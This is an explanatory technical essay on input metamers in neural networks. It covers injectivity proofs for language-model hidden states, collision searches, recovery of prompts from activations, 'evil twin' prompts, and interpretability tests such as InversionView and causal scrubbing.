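Let r(s; θ) be the last-token state of prompt s in a model with parameters θ. With probability one, both before and after training, r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ) for every pair of different prompts s and s′, so each prompt is the only member of its equivalence class.

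The second assumption excludes ReLU, which has a corner at zero. But Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 language models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, and all of them used smooth, real-analytic alternatives.

### Why collisions have probability zero

The proof starts with two fixed prompts and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the parameters:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

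The prompts collide wherever h is zero. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area. To rule out the first case, we need only find one setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts. If they differ in their last token or in length, the network can pass on the last token's embedding and position. Otherwise, one attention head can make the last token attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ.

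Suppose a model has a single parameter w, and two prompts have the states w and w². The prompts collide only if w is 0 or 1, which has probability zero for a random draw. With ReLU, the states might instead be ReLU(w) and ReLU(2w), which are both 0 for every negative w, so the prompts would collide.

There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, and the union of finitely many sets with zero volume also has zero volume. A random starting point therefore avoids every collision.

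Training could in principle undo this. Gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. For example, if the loss were w²/2 and η were 1, one step would move every w to 0. Nikolaou and colleagues show that, for the models and step sizes they consider, each step is locally invertible except on a set of measure zero. A step therefore cannot collapse a region of parameters with positive volume into a set of zero volume, so the trained parameters also avoid collisions with probability one.

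None of this is specific to language. A thousand lamps with random spectra would almost surely produce a thousand different sets of cone responses, even though each lamp usually has infinitely many metamers among all possible lights. Prompts are like those lamps, but a transformer does merge some inputs if any list of numbers can replace the token embeddings. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the same distinction: language models are invertible over a restricted set of inputs, but an arbitrary input made to approximate the model's output for an original input need not resemble that original at all.

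Anyone who can set a language model's parameters can create metamers deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings. Swapping one token for the other in the input then doesn't change the model's computation.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed collection of texts and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion per model. Two prompts counted as colliding only if every number in one state matched its counterpart in the other to within about one part in 100,000. No pair collided at any layer of any model. The table gives the smallest distance between any two states, which was always far above the 10⁻⁶ they mark as the collision threshold.

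| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

(The paper is inconsistent about the final layer. Elsewhere it gives minimum distances of 1.274 for Llama and 1.136 for Mistral.)

The distances grow with depth, but this does not mean that later layers separate prompts better. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, made similar measurements on Llama 3 and Qwen models and found that the states themselves get larger from layer to layer. After he corrected for their size, the smallest distances were roughly the same at every depth.

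In a second test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose states were closest to another prompt's, extended each one with every token in the vocabulary, and compared all the results. They again found no collision. They report over 343 billion pairs for each of two models, Gemma3-1B and GPT-2 Small. That figure fits Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens if they compared only extensions of the same prompt, but GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would then give only about 13 billion pairs.

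The closest pairs in Llama and Mistral were nearly identical pieces of Python code, typically differing only in blank lines at the end. People would also treat such texts as the same, whereas an image network's late-stage metamers often look like noise. But this contrast may come from the method, because the image metamers came from searches that could produce any picture, while these prompts were a sample of ordinary text and code. The test therefore gives little information about strings that nobody would write. It is more like the count of metamers in natural scenes, where no two points produced exactly equal cone responses either.

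The threshold is also much stricter than the tolerances that experimenters use for near matches, such as a relative distance of 0.1.

### Recovering a prompt from its states

If every prompt has its own state, it should be possible to work backwards from the state to the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the states at all positions of one layer:

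1. Try a token in the first position, run the model up to that layer, and compare the result with the recorded state for that position.
2. If they don't match, try another token. If they do, keep the token and move on to the next position.
3. Continue until every position has a token.

This works because the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, but SIPIT needs at most about a million trials. It usually needs far fewer, because it uses the gradient to estimate the right token's embedding and tries the tokens with the most similar embeddings first.

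SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small's states, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Each prompt had 20 tokens, and some were random strings. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. The method tolerates errors in the recorded states of less than half the smallest distance between the states of any two candidate tokens. It also recovered every 10-token prompt from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, after trying about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary for each token.

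SIPIT's success is limited evidence for the theorem, which covers all prompts, because at each step the algorithm only has to distinguish prompts that are identical except for their latest token. Recovering a prompt from its last-token state alone must be possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a search more like those for image metamers. They adjusted an embedding freely until it produced nearly the right state in GPT-2 Small, then looked for a real token close to it. This recovered 66.9 per cent of 10-token prompts exactly with their standard settings, and 97.5 per cent with more steps and more candidate tokens. On the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered everything and was about 47 times as fast as the more thorough version.

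Most of the mistakes involved very common tokens, such as "the", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of these tokens lie close together, so a tiny error can select the wrong one. They also infer that in parts of the embedding space, moving the embedding hardly changes the state. Near-metamers therefore seem to exist among embeddings even where real tokens have clearly different states.

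### How many prompts fit into one state?

The theorem assumes that activations are real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers store them with a limited number of bits. The following calculation, which does not come from any of these studies, shows that some different long prompts must therefore produce identical activations.

Suppose the last-token state consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each. That makes 65,536 bits, so there are at most 2 to the power of 65,536 different states. If the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, as in Llama 3.1, each token in a prompt carries log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits. There are more prompts than states once the number of tokens exceeds

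65,536 / 16.97 ≈ 3,862

Many current models accept much longer prompts. Even at 3,900 tokens, there are on average more than 2⁶⁴¹ prompts for each possible state. At least two much shorter prompts probably share a state, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 are likely to share a birthday. If the states were spread at random, prompts of about 1,930 tokens would be long enough to make this likely.

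The calculation does not identify any colliding prompts, and nearly all the prompts it counts are meaningless strings. Ordinary text is more predictable, so each token carries less information. If each token carried 4 bits, the same reasoning would guarantee a collision between two ordinary texts only once they were about 16,400 tokens long. The limit does not apply to SIPIT, which uses a separate state for every token, so the number of stored bits grows with the prompt.

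For some prompts, rounding matters much sooner. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. They proved that the two last-token states become arbitrarily close as the sequence gets longer, if information about position fades with distance. This is compatible with the injectivity theorem, since the states can be arbitrarily close without being equal, but a computer with limited precision may round them to the same values.

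As a simplified example, suppose a model only averages its tokens. If the prompt is a 0 followed by 50 ones, the average is 50/51, or about 0.9804. With 51 ones, it is 51/52, or about 0.9808. A common 16-bit format, bfloat16, can represent numbers just below 1 only in steps of 1/256. Both averages therefore round to 251/256, which makes the two prompts exact metamers.

In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found that adding another 1 to a string of about 50 ones changed the last-token state by little more than the limit of machine precision. When the digits varied, the effect took longer strings to appear, and in a copying task, commas after every third digit kept the states well apart. Nikolaou and colleagues compared prompts of different lengths in GPT-2 Small and found that the smallest distance between states rose with length and then levelled off. Their prompts were ordinary text and code,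 so the two results do not conflict.

Von Strauss also divided the distance between two states by the number of tokens in which the prompts differ. For the hardest pairs to separate, this ratio fell as prompts got longer, which he interprets as a move towards practical non-invertibility. But part of the fall may come from the division itself, because unrelated long prompts differ in more tokens than short ones.

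The effect of coarser rounding depends on what is rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the *weights* of three models to 8 or 4 bits and found no collisions. The smallest distance between states grew by a factor of 1.5 to 5. Von Strauss rounded the *activations*, which can merge two states directly. He found no collisions at 8 bits but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

### What a state stores and what the model uses

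Injectivity guarantees that a state contains enough information to identify the prompt, but not that the model uses that information. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the output is h₁ + 0.000001h₂. Both numbers can be read from the state, but h₂ has almost no effect on the output.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested 10,000 prompts that began with different Wikipedia passages but ended with the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox and a lazy dog. The most likely next word was "dog" every time, but the final-layer states retained traces of the earlier passages. The smallest distance between any two states ranged from 3.5 in Mistral-7B to 18.9 in Phi-4-mini.

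Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tried to separate the parts of a state that matter for prediction from the rest. He took the last-token state at a middle layer and calculated the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to it for many texts. From these gradients he found the 128 directions in which, by this estimate, small changes to the state affect the loss most. Then he altered the state in one of two ways and let the remaining layers finish their work:

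- P_B *keeps only* those 128 directions and removes everything else.
- P_I *removes* those 128 directions and keeps everything else.

He measured the change in the next-token probabilities by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average of log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome. It is zero only if the distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. If the probabilities of two words shift from 50–50 to about 67–33, the divergence is 0.06 nats. If a model gives a word a probability of 100 per cent and the altered version gives it 0.5 per cent, the divergence is about 5.3 nats. The table shows the median divergence.

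| Model | Numbers in the state | Keep only the 128 directions (P_B) | Remove the 128 directions (P_I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 2.97 | 5.85 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 4.26 | 7.01 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2,048 | 3.05 | 0.006 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 5.29 | 0.065 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 5,120 | 8.85 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 10.54 | 0.201 |

In the newer models, removing the supposedly most important directions hardly changed the prediction, while keeping only those directions ruined it. In the GPT-2 models, removing them did more damage than removing all the others. Bell notes that the gradient describes only very small changes, and removing 128 directions is a large one. The later layers of the newer models apparently compensate for the loss.

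The results for the three largest models may simply reflect the number of directions removed or kept. Removing 128 directions from Mistral's state leaves 97 per cent of them, and keeping only 128 leaves 3 per cent, so directions chosen at random might give a similar result. Bell's own check makes this more plausible. For each of these models, the directions he found with only 200 texts captured just 5 to 7 per cent of the gradients' total strength in another set of texts, while random directions would capture about 3 per cent. But the number of directions can't explain the difference between GPT-2 XL and TinyLlama, for which he used 2,000 texts each. Removing 128 directions leaves over 90 per cent of them in both models, yet it worsened GPT-2 XL's predictions by 7.01 nats and TinyLlama's by only 0.006.

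A state with 128 directions removed is nearly a metamer of the original state for the layers that follow. This is not evidence that two prompts can be metamers, because there may be no prompt that produces the altered state.

### Prompts with similar effects

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) extended the theorem from a model's states to the probabilities it gives to every possible next token. Almost surely, no two prompts lead to exactly the same list of probabilities. The extension has the same assumptions and likewise ignores rounding.

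Even so, very different prompts can have similar effects. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for prompts that would make a model respond as it does to a given prompt. They sampled 100 responses to the original prompt from Vicuna-7B, a 2023 chat model, and had GPT-4 guess the prompt from those responses. They then changed the tokens of this guess step by step to make the same responses as likely as possible.

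The results were mostly gibberish. For the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". GPT-4's guess was a question about how to aerate soil in a garden, which a human reader would find much closer in meaning to the original prompt, but the gibberish was closer to the original in its effect on the model. In the paper's five highlighted examples, the KL divergence from the original was 1.6 to 4.4 nats for the gibberish and 12.9 to 19.4 nats for GPT-4's guesses. Across 100 prompts, the search improved on GPT-4's guess 92 per cent of the time.

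These twins are only approximate matches. A divergence of 1.6 to 4.4 nats means that a typical response to the original prompt is roughly 5 to 80 times as likely with that prompt as with its twin, so a few responses would often be enough to tell which prompt produced them. The twins are also less alien than they look. The soil example keeps "aerate soil" and "ways", and "két" is Hungarian for "two".

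The surviving words may help explain why the twins also worked on other models. Late-stage image metamers usually have no such recognisable parts, and they rarely transfer. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 of Vicuna's twins to various models and asked GPT-4 to judge whether the responses answered the original prompts. The share of responses with the top rating ranged from 36 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku to 75 per cent for Gemini Pro. In Pythia, a family of models that differ only in size, twins made with larger models worked well on smaller ones, but those made with smaller models worked less well on larger ones.

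The twins match in their outputs, but their activations inside the model may be quite different. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites evidence that machine-made prompts and comparable natural text often follow distinct pathways through a model's layers. However, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) finds that prompts that describe a task activate some of the same attention heads as prompts that only give examples of it. When the researchers copied these heads' activations into a prompt that lacked information about the task, the effect was similar whichever kind of prompt the activations came from. So two prompts can nearly match in one component of a model and differ in the rest.

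How easy it is to find a near match also depends on the output. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) chose target probabilities for the next token and searched for prompts that would produce them. They came closest when the target was concentrated on a few tokens or spread over very many, and did worse in between. Targets that came from a language model were easier to approximate than random ones. So a prompt that makes one word almost certain probably has more near-metamers than one that leaves several words plausible.

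Two prompts can also match on one kind of text and differ on another, much as two surfaces can match under one lamp and not under another. Hu and colleagues instructed a model to love a particular animal and had it continue thousands of number sequences. They then searched for an instruction that would make these continuations as likely as possible. Three gradient-based methods produced gibberish that closed about half to two-thirds of the gap between no instruction and the original one. But when given the gibberish and asked about its favourite animal, the model named the right one only 7 to 9 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the original instruction and 4 per cent for none. A method designed to produce readable text fitted the numbers better, and 18 of its 20 instructions named the animal.

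## Can interchangeable inputs test an explanation of how a model works?

An explanation of a network is usually a claim about what one of its parts represents. For example, a researcher might propose that an activation in a language model represents only how often a certain letter occurs in the prompt. If so, all prompts with the same count should be interchangeable at that point in the network. Researchers can start from an activation, collect inputs that share it, and look for what they have in common. They can also start from an explanation, work out which inputs should be interchangeable, and swap their activations to see whether the model still works.

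### Collecting the inputs that share an activation

InversionView, the method that Huang and colleagues developed, starts from an activation and samples its ε-preimage, the inputs that match it within the tolerance ε. Letters and digits can't change in small steps, so a gradient search like the one for images is awkward here. Instead, the researchers train a decoder, much as Dosovitskiy and Brox did for images:

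1. Run many inputs through the model and record their activations.
2. Train the decoder to reproduce each input from its activation.
3. Give the decoder the reference's activation, with some added randomness, and have it generate a variety of inputs.
4. Run each of these through the original model, and count it as a match only if its activation is within ε of the reference's.

The last step keeps out false matches, however poor the decoder is. But the decoder could still miss whole groups of true matches, which would make the activation look more specific than it is. Huang and colleagues checked for this in their model that adds three-digit numbers, because the task is small, with only 810,000 possible inputs. They calculated how likely the decoder was to generate each input for only eight randomly chosen activations, and none of the close matches had an unusually low probability. For larger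 sets of inputs, they suggest writing counterexamples that break the proposed pattern and confirming that these fall outside the tolerance.

### Counting letters

In the counting task, the model reads a string such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:" and has to output 8, the number of times v occurs before the bar. Each string contains three different letters, each occurring one to nine times. A two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer answered 99.53 per cent of the test strings correctly. The tolerance was 0.1.

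In the first layer, the letter after the bar attends to its own earlier occurrences. The result identifies the letter clearly but the count only roughly. An MLP, a small network applied to each position separately, then sharpens the count, so that only strings with the same letter and the same count still match. In the second layer, the colon attends to the letter and picks up the count but little about the letter's identity, which is no longer needed for the answer, so strings with the same count of a different letter also match there.

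Huang and colleagues tested this account with *activation patching*, running a model on one input while replacing some of its activations with those from another. They paired strings that differed in a single character but had different counts, and measured how far each replacement shifted the model's scores towards the other string's count. Replacing the first layer's attention output at the letter produced the whole shift, and then also replacing the second layer's output at the colon added almost nothing. When they replaced the output at the colon first, that produced the whole shift, and replacing the output at the letter added nothing. We would expect this if the count travels along a single path from the letter to the colon.

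The account was still incomplete, because other activations also affected the answer when the paired strings could differ in every respect, including length. Longer strings tend to contain more of each letter, and the model uses length as a rough guide to the count. The first test could not have shown this, since both strings in each pair had the same length.

### Adding numbers

The addition model, which has two layers with four heads each, got 98.01 per cent of its test sums right. It predicts the first digit of the answer from its activations at the equals sign. Three of the first layer's heads bring in the hundreds digits of the two numbers, and the fourth brings in the tens digits. Once the model has combined these digits, the matching sums share hundreds digits and agree on whether the tens digits add up to at least ten.

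The ones digits are missing, although they sometimes matter. In 274 + 328, the tens digits add to 9, but the carry from 4 + 8 raises this to 10, so the answer is 602. A model that ignored the ones digits would start its answer with a 5. Huang and colleagues found no path that reliably delivers this carry, and report that this gap accounts for all the model's mistakes. Their explanation is well supported because it accounts for the errors as well as the correct answers.

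The matches also show how the model stores pairs of digits. It usually keeps the two digits separate, so a 2 and a 5 do not match a 3 and a 4. But when the tens digits add up to 9, it may store only their sum, so 7 + 2 matches 6 + 3 and 5 + 4. These are the only sums in which a carry from the ones digits can change the hundreds digit.

Huang and colleagues also applied InversionView to GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should supply "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified 26 attention heads that contribute to this behaviour and worked out their roles through specially designed experiments. Huang and colleagues' results suggested a different role for only three of them. One of the three seemed to carry almost no information, but this may be a side effect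 of the method. The decoder was trained only on sentences of this type, so if the head signals that a sentence *is* of this type, every candidate input would match and the method would miss the signal. The information an activation seems to carry therefore depends on which inputs the experimenter considers.

### Swapping activations to test an explanation

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a method that starts with the explanation. The researcher draws a diagram of the model's computation and a simpler diagram of what they think the model is doing, and states which parts correspond. The method then replaces each part's activation with one from a randomly chosen input that should be equivalent at that part if the explanation is right.

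Suppose a model takes three numbers and should output "yes" if the first or the second is greater than 3. The table shows a proposed explanation of the model's three parts and one possible set of swaps for the input (8, 0, 4).

| Part | What it computes, according to the explanation | Result for (8, 0, 4) | Input that supplies the new activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Whether the first number is greater than 3 | Yes | (5, 6, 7) |
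| B | Whether the second number is greater than 3 | No | (2, 1, 9) |
| C | Nothing relevant | – | (1, 9, 3) |

If the explanation is right, the model will still answer "yes". But if part A actually checks whether the first number is greater than 5, its activation for (5, 6, 7) means "no". Part B's activation for (2, 1, 9) also means "no", so the model wrongly answers "no". Over many random swaps, such errors reduce the model's performance.

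The full method also replaces the activations that feed into each part, working back from the output to the input, so one run can combine activations from dozens of inputs. It doesn't need a measure of distance between activations, because the model's performance is the test of whether the swaps were harmless. Swapped inputs must agree exactly on the proposed feature, so they form true equivalence classes, unlike inputs that only match within a tolerance. The drawback is that the method can't swap inputs that are only approximately equal on a continuous feature.

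A simpler way to test whether a part matters is to set its activation to zero. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* shows how this can mislead. Suppose a network normally relies on one part but has learned to use a backup when that part outputs zero. Setting the part to zero activates the backup, and performance hardly changes, so the part appears not to matter. Replacing its activation with one from another input would instead give the network wrong information, and performance would drop.

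### How much performance survives

Redwood's researchers express the result as the percentage of the loss that the model recovers:

loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_swapped) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

L_model is the model's normal loss, and L_swapped is its loss after the swaps. L_shuffled is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled at random among the inputs. A score of 100 per cent means the swaps left the average loss unchanged, and 0 per cent means the model did no better than with shuffled answers. The score can be negative or exceed 100 per cent.

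Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe one test in detail in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. A small transformer classified strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and, reading from right to left, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. The researchers proposed that two attention heads check the first condition and a third head checks the second.

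| Explanation | Loss | Loss recovered (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered model) | 0.0003 | 100 | 100 |
| Two heads check for equal numbers; a third checks the running order | 0.52 | 88 | 88 |
| The same, but the two heads also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93 | 91 |
| With details of how the two heads get their information | 0.53 | 88 | 87 |
| With details of how the third head gets its information | 0.68 | 84 | 88 |
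| With both sets of details | 1.22 | 72 | 82 |
| None (shuffled answers) | 4.30 | 0 | 61 |

The score fell as the explanation became more detailed, because a detailed explanation allows more swaps and so has more ways to be wrong. The most detailed version recovered 72 per cent of the loss, but the result looks weaker when measured by accuracy, which was 82 per cent, only just over half of the way from 61 to 100.

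The explanation in the second row scored highly despite being incomplete: it recovered 88 per cent of the loss but left out the check on the first parenthesis. Chan and colleagues point out that they could not have known from the score that something was missing. They already suspected it from earlier work on the model.

Redwood's researchers also tested an explanation of *induction heads*, attention heads that help a model to continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text and A appears again, the model predicts B. A simple account of how these heads work recovered only 35 per cent of the loss in a two-layer language model. This low score was useful because it showed that a plausible account left out most of what mattered. The score rose to 86 per cent after several changes to the account, such as letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

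### What a good score can hide

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two explanations that assign the same values to the same parts. If an explanation says only that a block of the network adds three numbers, the test can't show whether the block computes (a + b) + c or a + (b + c), because it checks only the steps that the explanation names. A more specific explanation solves this problem. Suppose the explanation also says that an inner part computes a + b, when that part actually computes b + c. For the input (1, 4, 2), the explanation allows the inner part's activation to be replaced with its activation for (3, 2, 6), since a + b is 5 in both cases. But this changes the inner part's value from 6 to 8 and the model's answer from 7 to 9.

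Changes in loss can also cancel out, because the score compares average losses. Suppose a model has a loss of 0 on half of its inputs and 2 on the other half, and the swaps reverse this. The average stays at 1 and the score is 100 per cent, although the loss changed on every input. This can happen only if the model makes mistakes before the swaps. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix defends the use of averages, arguing that comparing full outputs would also require explaining the model's noise. That is reasonable for studying why a model does well on average, but a researcher who wants to know how it reaches its answers should also check how much the individual outputs change.

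Swaps can even improve a model by making harmful noise partly cancel. Suppose two parts of a model each add the same random value, +1 or −1, to a score. Their sum is +2 or −2, so its average square is 4. If the swaps take the two parts' activations from different inputs, the values cancel half of the time and the average square falls to 2. Something similar happened with the parentheses model. When Chan and colleagues treated one of the signals reaching the third head as irrelevant and replaced it with random versions at each position, the score for one explanation rose from 77 to 81 per cent, an improvement they did not think was justified.

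To deal with such cases, Redwood Research proposes letting an opponent add details to the explanation, choosing those that change the score most. In the example, the opponent would specify that the two parts always agree. The swaps would then have to preserve that agreement, and the apparent improvement would disappear. If researchers left out a mechanism that matters, the opponent would add it.

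The result also depends on the data. If two features always occur together in the dataset, they define the same equivalence classes, and the test can't show which of them the model uses. In the three-number example, the test would not reveal part A's true threshold of 5 if the first number was never 4 or 5. If only one text in the dataset has a certain feature, there is nothing to swap it with. Redwood's researchers note that it would help to generate suitable inputs instead of picking them from existing data. InversionView's decoder and the gradient searches for images both generate inputs, but these are meant to produce similar activations, not to share a feature that the researcher has named.

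In a later review posted under the article, co-author Buck Shlegeris still thought the score was the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. But he had come to doubt that researchers would ever produce very faithful explanations of anything beyond toy models, and he recommended judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks. Another commenter replied that an explanation of how a small model does modular arithmetic had done quite well on the test.

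### Can any algorithm fit any network?

Causal scrubbing is related to a broader approach called *causal abstraction*, in which researchers look for a mapping between a network's activations and the variables of an algorithm. They run the network on one input, replace the activations that supposedly represent a variable with those from another input, and check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's after the same change. The share of matching outputs is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

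Researchers usually require the mapping to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can fit a network perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same outputs. One assumption is that no two inputs produce the same activations. The injectivity theorem establishes this for the last-token states of nearly all language models.

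Suppose a stage gives four inputs the activations 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, in no meaningful order. A flexible mapping can label 0.1 and 0.4 "yes" and the others "no", or assign the labels in any other way, so it can match any yes-or-no variable. To change the variable, it can write back whichever activation makes the later stages produce the required answer. The mapping then performs the computation that the explanation credits to the network. But if two of the inputs were exact metamers, with the same activation, no mapping could give them different labels, which would rule out any algorithm that has to tell them apart at that stage. Exact metamers can refute an explanation in this way, but a network has none if its states are injective, meaning that different inputs always produce different states.

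Experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this. They used the task with Mary and John on the Pythia models. With flexible mappings, they reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained models with random weights. They could also make the algorithm fit the smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

Allowing only linear mappings avoids the problem, but it assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they do not always do so. Researchers can also ask how complex the mapping has to be. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler mappings were enough for a perfect score as training progressed. The complexity needed may therefore be informative about a network even when the existence of a mapping is not. However, they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

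Causal scrubbing is less exposed to this objection because it only swaps activations that the model produced for real inputs, without translating them into values and back. But it lets researchers rewrite the model's computation in any mathematically equivalent form before they match it to an explanation, and Chan and colleagues call this one of the biggest theoretical problems with the method.

InversionView avoids the problem by choosing a distance and a tolerance, ε. With a tolerance of zero, each activation of an injective model would match only its own input, so the matches wouldn't show what the model ignores. A larger tolerance makes the matches informative only if differences smaller than ε don't matter to the rest of the network. Activation patching can test that assumption because it measures how changing an activation affects the later stages.

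### Putting activations into words

Some newer methods ask a language model to describe an activation instead of searching for matching inputs. This model, the *verbaliser*, receives activations from the model under study, the *target*, and a question about them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the verbaliser's answers reveal anything about the target that its input doesn't already reveal.

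They studied two methods. Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single token into the verbaliser, which often needs no further training. LIT inserts the activations of all the tokens and trains the verbaliser to answer questions about them. The test questions came from six categories used in earlier studies, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For comparison, they gave an untrained copy of the same model the original text and the question, without the activations. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

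| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64 | 61 |
| Patchscopes | 38 | 27 |
| Text only | 64 | 68 |

Neither method did better on average than reading the text. Patchscopes did much worse, even though it had one attempt at each question for every layer of the verbaliser and scored a point if any attempt contained the answer.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations, and had an ordinary copy of Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction alone. This method did at least as well as LIT in four of the six categories and worse in the other two. A verbaliser could therefore do well by recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge. These results do not prove that verbalisers work this way, but they mean that high scores on such questions are no evidence against it.

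The researchers separated the two sources of knowledge by creating a task in which the verbaliser had information that the target lacked. The verbaliser often answered from its own knowledge, so its description of the target was wrong. InversionView guards against this kind of error by requiring every input that its decoder generates to pass a check on the original model. A description in words has no built-in check, but it implies that certain inputs are interchangeable, so researchers could test it by swapping activations. If a verbaliser describes an activation as "a country that uses the euro", they could replace that activation with ones from prompts about other such countries and see whether the target still outputs the right currency.

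## What can a metamer test prove about invariance?

A metamer is evidence about two inputs at one stage of one network. Claims about invariance, such as "this network ignores colour", usually cover many inputs. One metamer can't establish a general claim, though it can refute one.

### What a single pair proves

Suppose a stage gives exactly the same activations for a photograph of a red car and one of a blue car. *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (2026) proves that a property can be recovered from a stored state exactly when all the inputs that lead to that state share the property. So no procedure that uses only these activations can name the right colour for both cars. A procedure that guesses at random will be wrong at least half the time on at least one of them.

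This doesn't show that the stage ignores colour, even for these two cars. The photographs may also differ in shape, and the effects of the two differences may cancel out. Similarly, the four-band eye responds to a change in any single band, but light x and light y match for it even though they differ in every band.

Even if two metamers differ only in colour, the stage may respond to colour in other images. For example, a unit that computes x₁x₂ ignores x₁ only when x₂ is 0.

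| Claim about the stage | What the two cars show |
|---|---|
| It separates all different inputs | False |
| Colour is always recoverable from it | False |
| It ignores colour in every image | Nothing either way |
| It ignores colour in most photographs of cars | Almost nothing |

A near match proves less than an exact one. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) point out that if a system's internal states for two images differ at all, some procedure could tell the images apart from those states. Therefore, no similarity threshold can certify that the system has lost the difference between the images.

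### Applying a named change

To find out whether a network ignores rotation, the obvious test is to rotate many images and measure how much the activations change. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, did this for single units. They set a threshold for each unit so that it "fired" for about 1 per cent of random inputs. Then they took inputs that activated the unit strongly, altered them slightly, and computed

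S = L / G

where L is the share of altered inputs for which the unit still fires and G is the share of random inputs for which it fires. Dividing by G prevents a unit from scoring well just by firing all the time. Such a unit has L = G = 1 and a score of 1, whereas a unit that fires for 1 per cent of random inputs and 40 per cent of altered ones scores 40. With G at 1 per cent, the highest possible score is 100.

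Some inputs were synthetic stripes, which are easy to shift or rotate by a known amount. Others were patches of natural video, each compared with the same patch up to five frames earlier or later. Video allowed tests of changes that are hard to simulate, such as an object turning in depth. In a two-layer network designed to tolerate small shifts, the score for shifted stripes rose from 68.7 in the first layer to 95.3 in the second. For objects turning in depth, it rose only from 10.7 to 19.3.

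Goodfellow and colleagues left the worst units out of a network's score, because a good network might use some units for an object's identity and others for its orientation. A high score therefore means that some units are invariant to rotation. The stage as a whole may still record the rotation perfectly, and then an image and its rotated copy are not metamers.

Newer tests compare whole layers. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) distinguishes a layer that loses information about a change to the image from one that encodes it differently. If rotating an image only rotates its pattern of activations, the activations change a lot but no information is lost. This property is called *equivariance*, and invariance is the special case in which the activations stay the same. For each layer, Lin and colleagues look for weighted sums of the original activations that correlate strongly with weighted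 sums of the activations for the altered images. High correlations give a high equivariance score. A high invariance score also requires the two sets of weights to be similar.

They tested a ResNet-18 on small photographs that were rotated by up to 15 degrees and slightly shifted and resized. Equivariance fell and invariance rose from the first layers to the last. Training on images altered in the same way raised both scores in the deepest layers, equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41. So the network could become more tolerant of changes in position without losing information about position.

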